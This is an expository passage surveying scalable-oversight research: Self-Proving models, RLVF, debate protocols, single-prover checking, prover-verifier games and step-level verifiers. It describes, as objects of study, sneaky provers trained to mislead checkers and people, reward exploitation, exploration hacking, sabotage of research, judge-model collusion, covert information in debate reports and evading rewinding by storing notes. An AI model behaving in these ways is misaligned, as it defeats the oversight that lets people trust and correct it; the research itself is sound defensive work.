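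Doubling the length of the proofs or halving $\varepsilon$ therefore quadruples the number of transcripts that the theorem shows to be sufficient, though training may need far fewer. Amit and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs, which designers of proof systems have long wanted for other reasons, also help with training.

An experiment with formal proofs shows how much length can matter. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a language model with 135 million parameters that learned to write long proofs by imitation. It predicted 96.4% of tokens correctly on held-out examples, but its pass rate on the first test of long proofs was zero. If errors were independent, a model with that accuracy would write a 100-token proof without a mistake about 2.5% of the time and a 200-token proof less than 0.1% of the time. Later versions of the system used a conventional program to write out the text of the proof.

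### What the concavity assumption costs

If agreement is concave, averaging the parameters of two models gives a model whose agreement is at least the average of theirs. There are also no minor peaks where training can get stuck. Neural networks don't satisfy this assumption. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, but averaging the original parameters with the swapped ones makes the two units identical, which usually makes the network worse. Amit and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for deep networks in general and offer the theorem as a guide to intuition.

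The concavity assumption also can't hold over an unlimited parameter space unless agreement is constant, in which case training changes nothing. Agreement is a probability, so it can't fall below zero, but a concave function that falls anywhere along a straight line keeps falling at least as fast from there on and would eventually become negative. For the theorem to apply to any learning, concavity must therefore be assumed only in a limited region, such as the parameter settings of size up to $B_{\mathrm{Norm}}$. The published algorithm has no step that keeps the parameters inside that region. Adding one is a standard repair and gives the same bound.

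The theorem also requires the model to agree almost perfectly with the transcripts, which is a stricter condition than producing valid proofs. Suppose half the transcripts for 212 and 159 contained 1 and −1 and the other half contained 4 and −5. No model could then agree with them more than half the time on that input, even if all its proofs were valid. So the honest prover has to give the same proof for a given input almost every time.

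### Learning from the verifier's verdicts

Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF) needs no transcripts from an honest prover. The model answers an input drawn from $\mu$ and tries to convince a copy of the verifier. Training makes every token the model wrote in that dialogue more probable if the verifier accepts, and ignores the dialogue otherwise. Amit and colleagues prove that, on average, these updates follow the gradient of verifiability itself, not just agreement, so a model that sends 4 and −5 for 212 and 159 gets full credit.

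The drawback is that the verifier gives very little information. Its verdict comes at the end of the dialogue, and a rejection doesn't show which token was at fault. A model whose proofs almost always fail therefore learns almost nothing. With batches of 2,048 inputs, a model with a verifiability of one in a million would produce an accepted dialogue about once in 500 batches, while a model with a verifiability of 48% would produce nearly 1,000 per batch. Amit and colleagues recommend starting with Transcript Learning and switching to RLVF once the model has some success, and Zhao and Kang report that practitioners usually work this way.

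If the model never proves its answer to a particular input, RLVF likewise gets no signal from that input, and the model can improve on it only through what it learns from other inputs. No theorem yet guarantees that RLVF converges. Amit and colleagues leave that for future work, since convergence is hard to prove for reinforcement learning in general.

Reinforcement learning often teaches models to exploit flaws in whatever scores them. A verifier with a soundness error of zero has no such flaws as long as its code is correct, so a model can earn the reward only by giving a right answer with a valid proof. With a positive soundness error $s$, the model could also learn to submit the wrong answers most likely to pass, but the verifier would still accept each with probability at most $s$.

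### Showing the work

Proof systems keep their messages short, but a short proof can be hard to write in one go. For 46 and 39, whose greatest common divisor is 1, the honest prover sends only the coefficients −11 and 13. It finds them with the extended version of Euclid's method:

| Row | Number | Coefficient of 46 | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 39 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
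| 4 | 4 | −5 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Result | 1 | −11 | |

The quotient in each row is how many times the next number fits into the current one. Multiplying the next row by this quotient and subtracting the result from the current row gives the row after next. For example, 39 − 5 × 7 = 4, and in the column of coefficients 0 − 5 × 1 = −5. The last row means that 1 = −11 × 46 + k × 39 for some whole number k, and division gives k = 13.

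In annotated Transcript Learning, every training example includes the first few rows of this table between the answer and the coefficients. The trained model writes such rows itself before it writes the coefficients, and a simple program removes them before the proof reaches the verifier. Because the verifier receives exactly what it received before, a mistake in the rows does no harm if the coefficients are right, correct rows can't make wrong coefficients pass, and the soundness proof still holds.

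Amit and colleagues compare annotations to chain-of-thought, the intermediate reasoning that language models write before an answer. But in the divisor task, the model states its answer before it writes the rows, so the rows can help it only with the proof.

### The divisor experiment

Amit and colleagues tested these methods on their divisor network, a 6.3-million-parameter transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models). They trained it from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, sampling small numbers more often than large ones, so about half were below 100. The Transcript Learning runs lasted 100,000 iterations of 1,024 examples each.

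| Training | Right answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated Transcript Learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The first model never learned to write a proof, so the verifier could not accept any of its answers. Learning to prove lowered the others' accuracy by about one percentage point. With 1,000 test pairs, the differences in accuracy between the three provers are within sampling error, but the differences in verifiability are far larger. After plain Transcript Learning, the model failed to prove about four in ten of its answers, and nearly all of those unproven answers were correct.

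Some of the reported figures for the experiment differ. RLVF reaches 78.3% in the main results, but the paper's text describes a rise from 40% to 79.3%, and a graph caption gives the starting point as 48%. Lecture slides by co-author Paradise (*Self-Proving Models*, 2026) give 96.7% for the annotated model instead of 96.0%. These differences don't change the ranking of the methods.

The RLVF run took one month and four days to complete four million iterations on a machine with a single graphics processor, while the annotated runs took about 75 minutes each. But annotation requires an algorithm whose intermediate steps someone can record. No such algorithm is known for the tasks that would justify a Self-Proving model, so RLVF may be the only method available for them, and it still needs a model that can already prove some of its answers.

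A follow-up test varied the number of rows in the annotation, with three training runs for each setting. More rows gave higher verifiability. At every setting, the models proved more answers than they could have by only carrying out Euclid's method row by row, so they must have learned to do some of the remaining calculation without writing it out. A model limited to the written rows could prove answers only for pairs that the method finishes within those rows. With three rows, it would succeed on 212 and 159, which take two rounds, and fail on 46 and 39, which take five. Amit and colleagues used a sample of 100,000 pairs to estimate the share that such a model could prove.

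The base in which the model writes numbers also mattered. In base 10, the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5. In base 210, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, it also shows divisibility by 3 and 7. Charton had earlier found that transformers compute greatest common divisors more accurately in bases with many different prime factors. Amit and colleagues trained models in 68 bases, 17 each with one, two, three and four different prime factors, and found that verifiability also rose with the number of factors. The effect was only a few percentage points, in shorter runs with about a tenth of the data. The verifier checks the same arithmetic in every base, so the difference comes entirely from how easily the model learns to write the proof.

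### Larger models, but weaker verifiers

Researchers have used a modified form of RLVF to train much larger models. Paradise's slides trace this form to Tülu 3, a language model that Lambert and colleagues released in November 2024. They trained it with "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", which Paradise presents as an implementation of RLVF with several practical additions, including a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. At eight billion parameters, the method did better than direct preference optimization, a common alternative, on two mathematics benchmarks and one that tests whether a model follows instructions. Other groups have since applied it to medical reasoning and robotics.

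These results show that verdicts can train large models, but they don't provide the worst-case guarantee. Paradise notes that the verifiers in this work have rarely been provably sound. For mathematics questions, the reward typically depends on whether the final answer matches a stored solution. This check works in training, where the solutions are known, but users can't apply it to the answer to a new question.

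Formal verification of software comes closer to the original idea. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports on training with feedback from Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks that code meets its specification. The model made eight attempts at each problem, and the whole run used about 200,000 calls to the verifier. The reward rose quickly, but it included partial credit for programs that compiled and then failed verification. Partial credit helps a model that rarely succeeds, but it means the score no longer measures only verifiability. The paper cautions that a rising reward doesn't establish that the model got better at writing verified programs.

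*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) describes a model trained on proofs about seL4, an operating-system kernel. The training examples alternate between commands for the proof assistant Isabelle and explanations of each step in ordinary language. These explanations are similar to annotations, and they also narrow the gap between proofs and natural language that Gozon and Tian point out.

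Imitation is weaker when a dialogue has many rounds. The model trains on the honest prover's conversations, but in use it has to continue from its own earlier replies, which may create situations the transcripts don't cover. The divisor task barely tests this because it has only one message. In a related result, *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves that training a verifier to copy a perfect verifier's transcripts can fail in cases where learning through interaction succeeds.

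Self-Proving models are also limited because each task must be exactly defined and needs a sound, hand-written verifier. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes them as a method for computations that already have an interactive proof. Each task also needs its own trained model, so the network that proves greatest common divisors can't prove anything else. Paradise lists a universal Self-Proving model as an open problem. It would receive the verifier along with the question and prove its answer to any verifier in some broad class.

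## Debate and proofs about human judgment

All the verifiers described so far rely on an exact definition of the right answer. Many questions have no such definition. For example, only people can judge whether a contract protects the client or whether a statistical method suits a study. *How to Avoid Debate*, by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, considers a model that drafts long contracts. A lawyer could read every passage of one contract, but paying for this on every draft the model writes in training would cost far too much.

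Theorists represent the lawyer as an oracle, a function that answers any yes-or-no question in one step without showing how it reached the answer. The computation to be checked may consult the oracle thousands of times. A useful verifier checks the result by asking the oracle only a few questions.

### Why classical proofs do not carry over

In the last step of the sum-check protocol, the verifier evaluates the formula's polynomial at values such as $x=5$ and $y=2$, which it can do only because it has the whole formula. Suppose the formula includes the condition "the lawyer would approve the clause with this number", with the number written in binary. The verifier would then need the lawyer's opinion of a clause whose number has 5 and 2 among its binary digits. No such clause exists, because binary digits can only be 0 or 1, and nobody can use algebra to extend the lawyer's judgment to it.

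In complexity theory, a result relativizes if it remains true whatever oracle the prover and verifier can consult. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, so it gives no protocol for questions of human judgment.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that no protocol can fill this gap in general. In the random oracle model (ROM), the oracle's answers are random and one answer reveals nothing about another. The same idea applies to a contract with 1,000 clauses that is acceptable only if the lawyer would approve every one. Suppose an honest prover can convince the verifier when the lawyer would approve them all. Now suppose the lawyer would refuse one clause, chosen at random. A dishonest prover can pretend that the lawyer approves it and send the same messages the honest prover would have sent. The verifier can notice the difference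 only by asking the lawyer about that clause. If it asks about ten clauses, its chance of noticing is at most 1%.

In general, the verifier must ask a number of questions proportional to the number asked during the computation. More rounds of conversation do not help, and neither does limiting the dishonest prover's computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* traces the problem to computations whose result depends on every oracle answer being correct. A lawyer's opinions are not random, so the theorem does not rule out shortcuts that exploit patterns in them, but a verifier would have to know those patterns.

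### Debate and obfuscated arguments

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding a second prover. Two models, usually called Alice and Bob, defend opposite answers before a human judge. If Alice claims that the lawyer would approve all 1,000 clauses, Bob names one that the lawyer would refuse, and the lawyer reads only that clause.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a longer argument. A model submits a large change to a program, and a reviewing model claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first model traces the function's steps, and the reviewer disputes one of them. In the end the two disagree only about which version of a library the program uses, which a person can look up.

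With optimal play, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, and this result does relativize. It avoids the impossibility theorem because Bob tells the judge where to look. But debate is sound, meaning the judge rejects a wrong answer from any Alice, only if Bob is honest and able to find her mistake. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that the two models must have equal abilities and the right incentives, and that one of them must be truthful; an operator who could be sure of that would have less need of oversight.

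Even an honest Bob can fail. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both models can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that a number has factors without finding them. Alice divides the candidates for the smaller factor into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but not which. He picks an interval, Alice divides it into ten more, and they repeat this for about 300 rounds, until a single candidate is left. If Bob has been guessing, the chance that this candidate is the factor is about one in $10^{300}$.

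Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020 as "obfuscated arguments", after it came up in debate experiments. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can win without being more capable than Bob. One remedy, published in 2024, requires Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. This protects Bob, but it loses the advantage of expanding only the disputed part of a long argument.

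### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give Bob an easier task. Alice still breaks her claim into sub-claims, but Bob only estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If she is right, her reward is proportional to the size of his error. The protocol measures the error against Bob's estimates in the next round and, at the end, against a human judgment.

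In the example of the 600-digit number, Bob can say that each of the ten intervals has a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice can't tell which interval contains a factor, so she will probably pick one without, where Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. After another such round, his estimate is off by about one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw she can't locate herself.

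However, Bob can also defeat a correct argument by giving many sub-claims a slightly low probability. Honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument, meaning that if each sub-claim has at most probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability $\rho\epsilon$ of being wrong, for some modest number $\rho$. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem incorrect. Three of the present co-authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has the corrected theorem.

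If an honest Alice has a stable argument and knows the answers to all its sub-claims, her expected payoff in a debate with $d$ levels is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. The soundness guarantee is that for every strategy of Alice's there is a strategy for Bob such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[\text{Alice's payoff}]\ \le\ \frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a small error that shrinks as Bob uses more computation. Alice can therefore earn the full payoff only if she is right on nearly all inputs from the distribution $\mu$. This is enough to reward honesty in training, but an attacker who can choose the question may find one of the exceptions.

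The order of the two quantifiers makes Bob's strategy depend on Alice's, so the guarantee concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then finds the best reply. The proof builds Bob's strategy by correcting his estimates wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. This construction requires knowing the truth, so nobody can carry it out in practice, and training has to find a good Bob in some other way. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also lists as open problems that Bob can no longer make counterarguments and that an honest Alice must estimate probabilities accurately to know which sub-claim to pick.

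### A protocol that works on every input

In October 2026 Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replaced the average-case guarantee with a worst-case one for the same class of problems. The participants first agree on a simple rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote, and on a limit $\rho$ for how sensitive an argument may be. The debate then runs as follows:

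1. Alice states her answer, breaks it into sub-claims and says which of them are true. If the agreed rule does not lead from these statements to her answer, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in the sub-claims. If the sensitivity is above $\rho$, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice must defend what she said about it, and the debate returns to step 1.
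4. After $d$ levels, a person judges the one claim that remains. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

To calculate the sensitivity, Bob gives each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i$ of zero or more. The weights must add up to at least 1 in every set of sub-claims that would change the result if Alice's statements about all of them were reversed. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights under this condition. Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight.

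If Alice's answer is false, correcting all her false statements would change the result, so those statements form one of these sets and have a total weight of at least 1. The weight of all the sub-claims together is at most $\rho$, so Bob picks a false statement with a probability of at least $1/\rho$. Alice then has to defend it at the next level. Over $d$ levels,

$$\Pr[\text{Alice loses}]\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho^{d}}.$$

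Li and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that is true if most papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 600 papers, and Alice names 400 that she says support her claim. If the claim is false, at most 300 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 100 of the 400. Bob gives each of the 400 a weight of 1/100, for a total of 4, and picks one at random. His chance of picking a paper she is wrong about is at least 1/4.

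With three such levels, one run catches Alice with probability at least $1/4^3$, or 1/64. Over 293 independent runs, the probability of catching her is at least 99%. Each run needs one human judgment, whereas the full argument has 216 million final claims. The next table shows how the number of judgments needed depends on Alice's margin, with the same margin at every level.

| Papers that Alice says support her | False statements needed to mislead | Sensitivity | Runs for a 99% chance over three levels |
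|---|---|---|---|
| 600 of 600 | 300 | 2 | 35 |
| 400 of 600 | 100 | 4 | 293 |
| 330 of 600 | 30 | 11 | 6,128 |
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 50 | about 576,000 |

Bob doesn't need to know which statements are false. For a rule as simple as a majority vote, an operator could run his part as an ordinary program. Soundness would then hold on every input and against every Alice, without anyone having to trust a second model. People would still have to confirm that the rule is a valid way to settle the claim. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both players, so neither can do better by departing from it, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable and tractable with this kind of equilibrium than with a Stackelberg equilibrium.

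### The price in rejected answers

The last row of the table shows how the guarantee leads the protocol to reject a true claim. If 50 of 99 papers support Alice's claim, the claim is true, but a single mistake about those 50 would reverse the result. With a limit of 4, she loses at step 2, before anyone looks at a paper. The protocol rejects all such arguments because it can't efficiently tell the true ones from the false ones. It also rejects the argument about the 600-digit number, because a claim that requires all ten intervals to be free of factors has a sensitivity of 10. It would reject the same argument about a number that was prime.

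Alice needs only one argument within the limit, so she can sometimes look for a better one. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests asking a question in several ways or of several people and taking the majority answer. That makes each answer more reliable, but it doesn't help when the result itself depends on one paper out of 99. Mathematical proofs depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handing mathematical sub-claims to Lean and keeping debate for less exact ones.

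An honest Alice also has to know the right answer to every sub-claim that may come up. Suppose her main claim is true but four of her 400 supporting statements are wrong. In each run, Bob has a 1/100 chance of picking one of the four, and Alice then has to defend a false statement over two more levels, where she loses at least one time in 16. If the operator rejects her answer after a single loss, the chance of rejection over 293 runs is at least about one in six.

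Any other protocol would also need many questions to the oracle. Li and colleagues considered any argument whose sensitivity is at least $\rho$ at each of its $d$ levels and in which no final question appears twice. They proved that a checker that is right 99% of the time must ask the oracle at least $0.98\,\rho^d$ questions, even if it can see the whole argument, work with an honest Bob and talk freely to Alice. For a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, that is 63 questions, compared with 293 in their own protocol. As in the theorem on random oracles, they proved this by placing false answers where the checker rarely looks.

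The lower bound assumes that the checker can only ask people questions and can't examine how they decide. Interactive proofs such as those behind IP = PSPACE are powerful because they use the inner workings of the computation. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgment, though relaxing the assumption in some weaker way might still lead to better protocols.

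### One prover and a list of answers

Three months earlier, Chen, Kalai and Xi had shown how to do without Bob if the computation is robust. A computation is $\varepsilon$-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. The prover first fixes a list of all the questions and answers in the computation, then proves that these answers lead to the result it claims. This proof doesn't involve the oracle, so classical interactive proofs can handle it. Finally, the verifier checks a random sample of the answers with people.

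If a computation is $\varepsilon$-robust, its claimed result can be wrong only if more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the listed answers are wrong. When the result of a 5%-robust computation is wrong, 90 random checks have a 99% chance of finding a wrong answer. In the example with 400 supporting papers out of 600, a false claim requires at least 100 wrong answers, so each random check has at least a 1/6 chance of finding one, and 26 checks are enough to reach 99%. Bob needs only 17 at a single level, because he draws from the 400 papers whose support matters. Li and colleagues describe robustness as a special case of low sensitivity in which every answer has the same weight.

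The debate protocol tests whether a result depends on a few answers and rejects the argument if it does, even when the result is correct. The single-prover protocol assumes robustness, so it can accept a wrong result when that assumption is false. Suppose 300 of 600 papers support a claim, the prover lists 301, and the verifier wrongly assumes that the computation is 5%-robust. The verifier's 90 checks have a 15% chance of including the one false entry, so the wrong answer passes 85% of the time. The operator therefore has to establish robustness separately.

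The prover must also commit to its list before it learns which answers the verifier will check. Chen, Kalai and Xi use checksums for this, but when questions come in stages, with later ones depending on earlier answers, the number of human judgments grows with the number of stages. A second version uses cryptography and needs only about $1/\varepsilon$ judgments, but it is only computationally sound, meaning that its guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power.

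*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) achieves a similar number without cryptography, because the operator controls the machine the model runs on. After the model writes its list, the verifier saves the model's state and asks about one entry. The verifier then restores that state before asking about the next entry, so the model can't adapt its reply to earlier questions. The method fails if the model can store notes somewhere the verifier doesn't rewind.

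In an experiment with a small image classifier as the oracle, the verifier asked a median of about 76 questions to check computations with up to 67 million oracle calls. The soundness error was $2^{-40}$, less than one in a trillion. Checking was only faster than redoing the work for computations with more than about seven million calls. The single-prover methods also require someone to write out the whole computation in advance, while Alice can build her argument as she goes in a debate.

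### Judges who make mistakes

Both approaches count as true whatever the oracle would say. Human judges make mistakes, and the effect depends on whether the mistakes are random.

If the judge is wrong about 1% of final claims, at random, an honest Alice survives all 293 runs only about 5% of the time, so the operator has to tolerate some losses. An honest Alice loses 1% of runs and a dishonest one at least 2.5%. Telling them apart with an error of less than 1% on each side takes about 1,600 runs. For the single-prover protocol with 5% robustness, the number of checks rises from 90 to about 300.

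Repetition doesn't help if people consistently misjudge some kind of claim. Alice chooses how to break up her argument, so she can make her false statements end in claims of that kind. A judge who is right 99% of the time on typical claims may then be wrong on every claim that matters, and the soundness theorem doesn't protect against this.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a judge's mistakes also do damage in training. In their model, the debaters do not know the judge's standards in advance. They propose an answer to each new question, produce a debate and see the verdict, but never the right answer. Let $m$ be the maximum number of wrong answers that the best deterministic learner might give while learning from a perfect judge. For some problems, $k$ wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional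 to $k\cdot m$. Lechner and colleagues also give a randomized strategy that makes at most $16km$ mistakes on average.

A learner that sees the right answers after each question does much better. If $k$ of those answers are wrong, it makes about $k$ mistakes, plus terms that become relatively small as $k$ grows, so its error rate approaches that of its feedback. In debate, the error rate may stay several times higher. These results concern constructed problems, and nobody yet knows how closely real training resembles them.

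Lechner and colleagues also compared debaters who oppose each other with debaters who cooperate to learn the truth. In one of their examples, opposing debaters get half of all questions wrong in the worst case, however long they train, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. But an operator who could rely on both models to pursue the truth would have little need for a debate.

Training a model with unreliable judges mostly leads to rejections, provided that reliable judges check every answer again when the model is in use. Wrong answers can also pass if the unreliable judges do that checking too.

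Alice also has some freedom in how she reaches a correct verdict, and soundness does not limit what else the judge comes to believe from reading the arguments. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a version of debate in which Alice reports probabilities and Bob may challenge them. Alice can shade her reports by amounts too small to lose the debate. The transcript then carries information on something the judge never asked about, and the total amount of this information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

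### What a safety case needs besides a sound protocol

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Their safety case covers a slightly superhuman model that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. They use debate mainly to train the model, and their example is prover-estimator debate.

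The developer must first show that training has reached the equilibrium the theory describes. A model might deliberately avoid certain winning strategies so that training does not reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. The developer would need evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards in this way. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get such evidence reliably. They suggest, among other ideas, training Bob further against a fixed Alice to see whether her reward falls.

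The second requirement is that a model at equilibrium gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases. This depends on the protocol's soundness and the quality of human judgment. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to cancel out over training and worry only about systematic ones. Later results by Lechner and colleagues cast doubt on this. In one of their examples, cooperating debaters with a perfect judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they train. If the judge instead gives an average of $k$ wrong verdicts, placed at random, every strategy makes at least $1.5k$ mistakes on average.

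Third, the error rate must not rise once the model is in use, when it may get new kinds of questions or behave differently than it did in training. Buhl and colleagues would therefore keep running debates about the model's answers and actions and keep retraining it on the results.

Finally, the setting must tolerate the errors that remain. In the sketch, the model works in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre and uses the paper only if it passes several debates in a row. Because nobody can predict the remaining errors, the sketch assumes that each one does as much harm as possible. Where a few errors could be disastrous, retraining would come too late, so the developer would need much stronger evidence about how the model behaves outside training.

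The October 2026 protocol strengthens the second part of this case, because its soundness no longer depends on an average over inputs or on a Bob tailored to Alice. It does not strengthen the other three parts. An operator could also use the protocol to check each answer before anyone relies on it, but even in the favourable example above, this requires 293 human judgments per answer. Buhl and colleagues assume that a model trained to imitate human judges will decide most debates. The developer then has to show that this model imitates people accurately and does not collude with the model it is judging.

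## When the verifier is a trained model or a person

A model that imitates human judges is itself a verifier, and nobody can prove it sound in the way that a paragraph of algebra proves the divisor verifier sound. The same is true of a person. What remains is a test. Someone submits wrong answers, counts how many get through, and reports the share

$$\hat s=\frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{wrong answers submitted}}.$$

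When a trained model or a person is the verifier, the measured rate at which it accepts wrong answers applies only to the provers and questions tested. If a verifier rejects 1,000 wrong answers in a row from one prover on one kind of question, it probably accepts fewer than 0.3% of that prover's wrong answers to such questions. Another prover could get wrong answers accepted more often.

### Training against a prover that cheats

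Researchers first tried to close this gap by training the verifier and prover against each other. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) set two neural networks a yes-or-no question. Training rewarded the verifier for the right answer and the prover for getting a "yes", whatever the right answer was. In one task, the question was about the colour of a plus sign in a 10-by-10 image. The verifier could examine only part of the image, and the prover sent it a location to look at. After training, the prover sent the plus sign's location if its colour made "yes" the right answer. Otherwise it sent the location of the most convincing patch, which the verifier rejected.

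The result depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, it does best by sending uninformative messages, because the verifier would use any information against it. If the verifier sees the question before it commits, it can adopt a rule that always gives the right answer to that question without checking anything. But if the verifier commits to a rule before the question arrives and the prover then responds, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. If the verifier's rule accepted some wrong proof, the prover would send that proof, and the verifier would do better with a rule that rejected it.

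The theorem assumes that a complete and sound rule is among those the verifier can learn, and it doesn't guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium. High accuracy during training is poor evidence of reaching it, because the verifier may have learned to recognize some habit in the prover's messages instead of checking them. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. They also used an optimizer to search for messages that the verifier would accept. In the image task, all of the verifier's "yes" verdicts were right against the retrained prover, and 99% were right against the optimized messages. A verifier trained with a prover that always helped was wrong every time it said "yes". Anil and colleagues warned that the verifier might still accept some wrong proofs that are hard to find.

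Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, moved the game to language models and grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. Each round had three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learned to score right solutions above wrong ones.
2. A larger model learned to write solutions under two prompts. As a "helpful" prover it earned rewards for right solutions that the verifier scored highly, and as a "sneaky" prover for wrong ones.
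3. The new solutions joined the verifier's training data, and both models started again from their original state.

Their definition of soundness covers only provers from the same family as the helpful one, and they tested it with only a few attacks, in which they trained new sneaky provers against a finished verifier. They counted the training steps until the wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful prover's right ones, or until a prover rewarded for the score alone got fewer than 20% of its answers right. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained open to attack until round four. With a hundredth, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. These figures measure how much training an attack takes, so an attacker who trained for longer might still succeed. The verifier also had to be the right size. With a ten-thousandth of the prover's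 computing power, training became unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round.

Kirchner and colleagues also gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. The contractors' accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose over the rounds, so training against a small model made solutions easier for people to check too. But in a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws, their accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell, so the same training run also produced a model that was better at misleading people.

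### What checkable answers cost in accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues found that a prover rewarded only for right answers solved more problems than one trained for checkability, but its solutions grew long and eventually became largely unintelligible, while the other prover's solutions stayed readable. They called the loss of accuracy from training for checkability a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% with checkability training and 80% when only right answers are rewarded.

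One likely cause is that the same text had to serve as both the model's working and the proof. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested using a second model to write the proof, and Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answer. A sneaky translator, given the right answer so that it could avoid it, played against the verifier as before. They used small, older models, with seven billion parameters for the solver and translators and 1.5 billion for the verifier.

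| System | Right answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. However, a translator that copies answers will match the solver's accuracy even if its proofs are bad, and Kim and Lee did not test the proofs on people. They also note that the prover in the ordinary game could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score.

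One of their printed examples gives reason for caution. The question asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds, the faithful translator works out that today's number is 126 and then gives the answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps but answers 126. A reader can tell which solution is right only by doing the missing addition. Both the 2024 game and the 2026 version grade a solution by its final answer, so the reward doesn't directly depend on whether the steps support that answer.

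### Learning to check each step

*Verify to Amplify* studies verifiers that check a solution one step at a time. It assumes that one verifier in a set of candidates is right about every step, and that an expert marks the first faulty step in each training solution. The learner isn't told which candidate is always right, but it can discard any that the expert contradicts.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. If the learner follows the majority, each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so it makes at most nine mistakes, but some of them may be acceptances of wrong steps. If it accepts a step only when all remaining candidates accept it, it never accepts a wrong one, because the perfect candidate is always among them. This gives a learned verifier worst-case soundness, whatever wrote the solution. However, a false rejection may eliminate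 only one candidate, so the learner can make as many as 999 false rejections.

The worst case arises when exactly one of 1,000 possible solutions is wrong and each candidate rejects a different one. A learner that may never accept the wrong solution can end up rejecting all 999 right ones. If it may accept the wrong solution once, it can accept everything until the expert points out that solution, and it makes no other mistake. In general, a learner that has $n$ candidates and may accept $k$ wrong steps makes at most on the order of $n^{1/(k+1)}$ mistakes in the worst case.

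Some tasks have much lower bounds on false rejections. In a river-crossing puzzle with unknown rules, a verifier can keep a list of moves known to be legal and reject everything else. Each false rejection adds a legal move to the list, so the number of false rejections can't exceed the number of legal moves. The general bounds are useless for neural networks. A network with a million 16-bit parameters has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so the bound for a perfectly sound learner has nearly five million digits.

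A good step-by-step verifier can also make a weak model far more reliable. A model with a 50% chance of writing each step correctly completes a 20-step solution about once in a million attempts. If a perfect verifier lets it try each step up to 15 times, it succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. With a learned verifier, the combined system outputs either a solution or "I don't know", and after successful training

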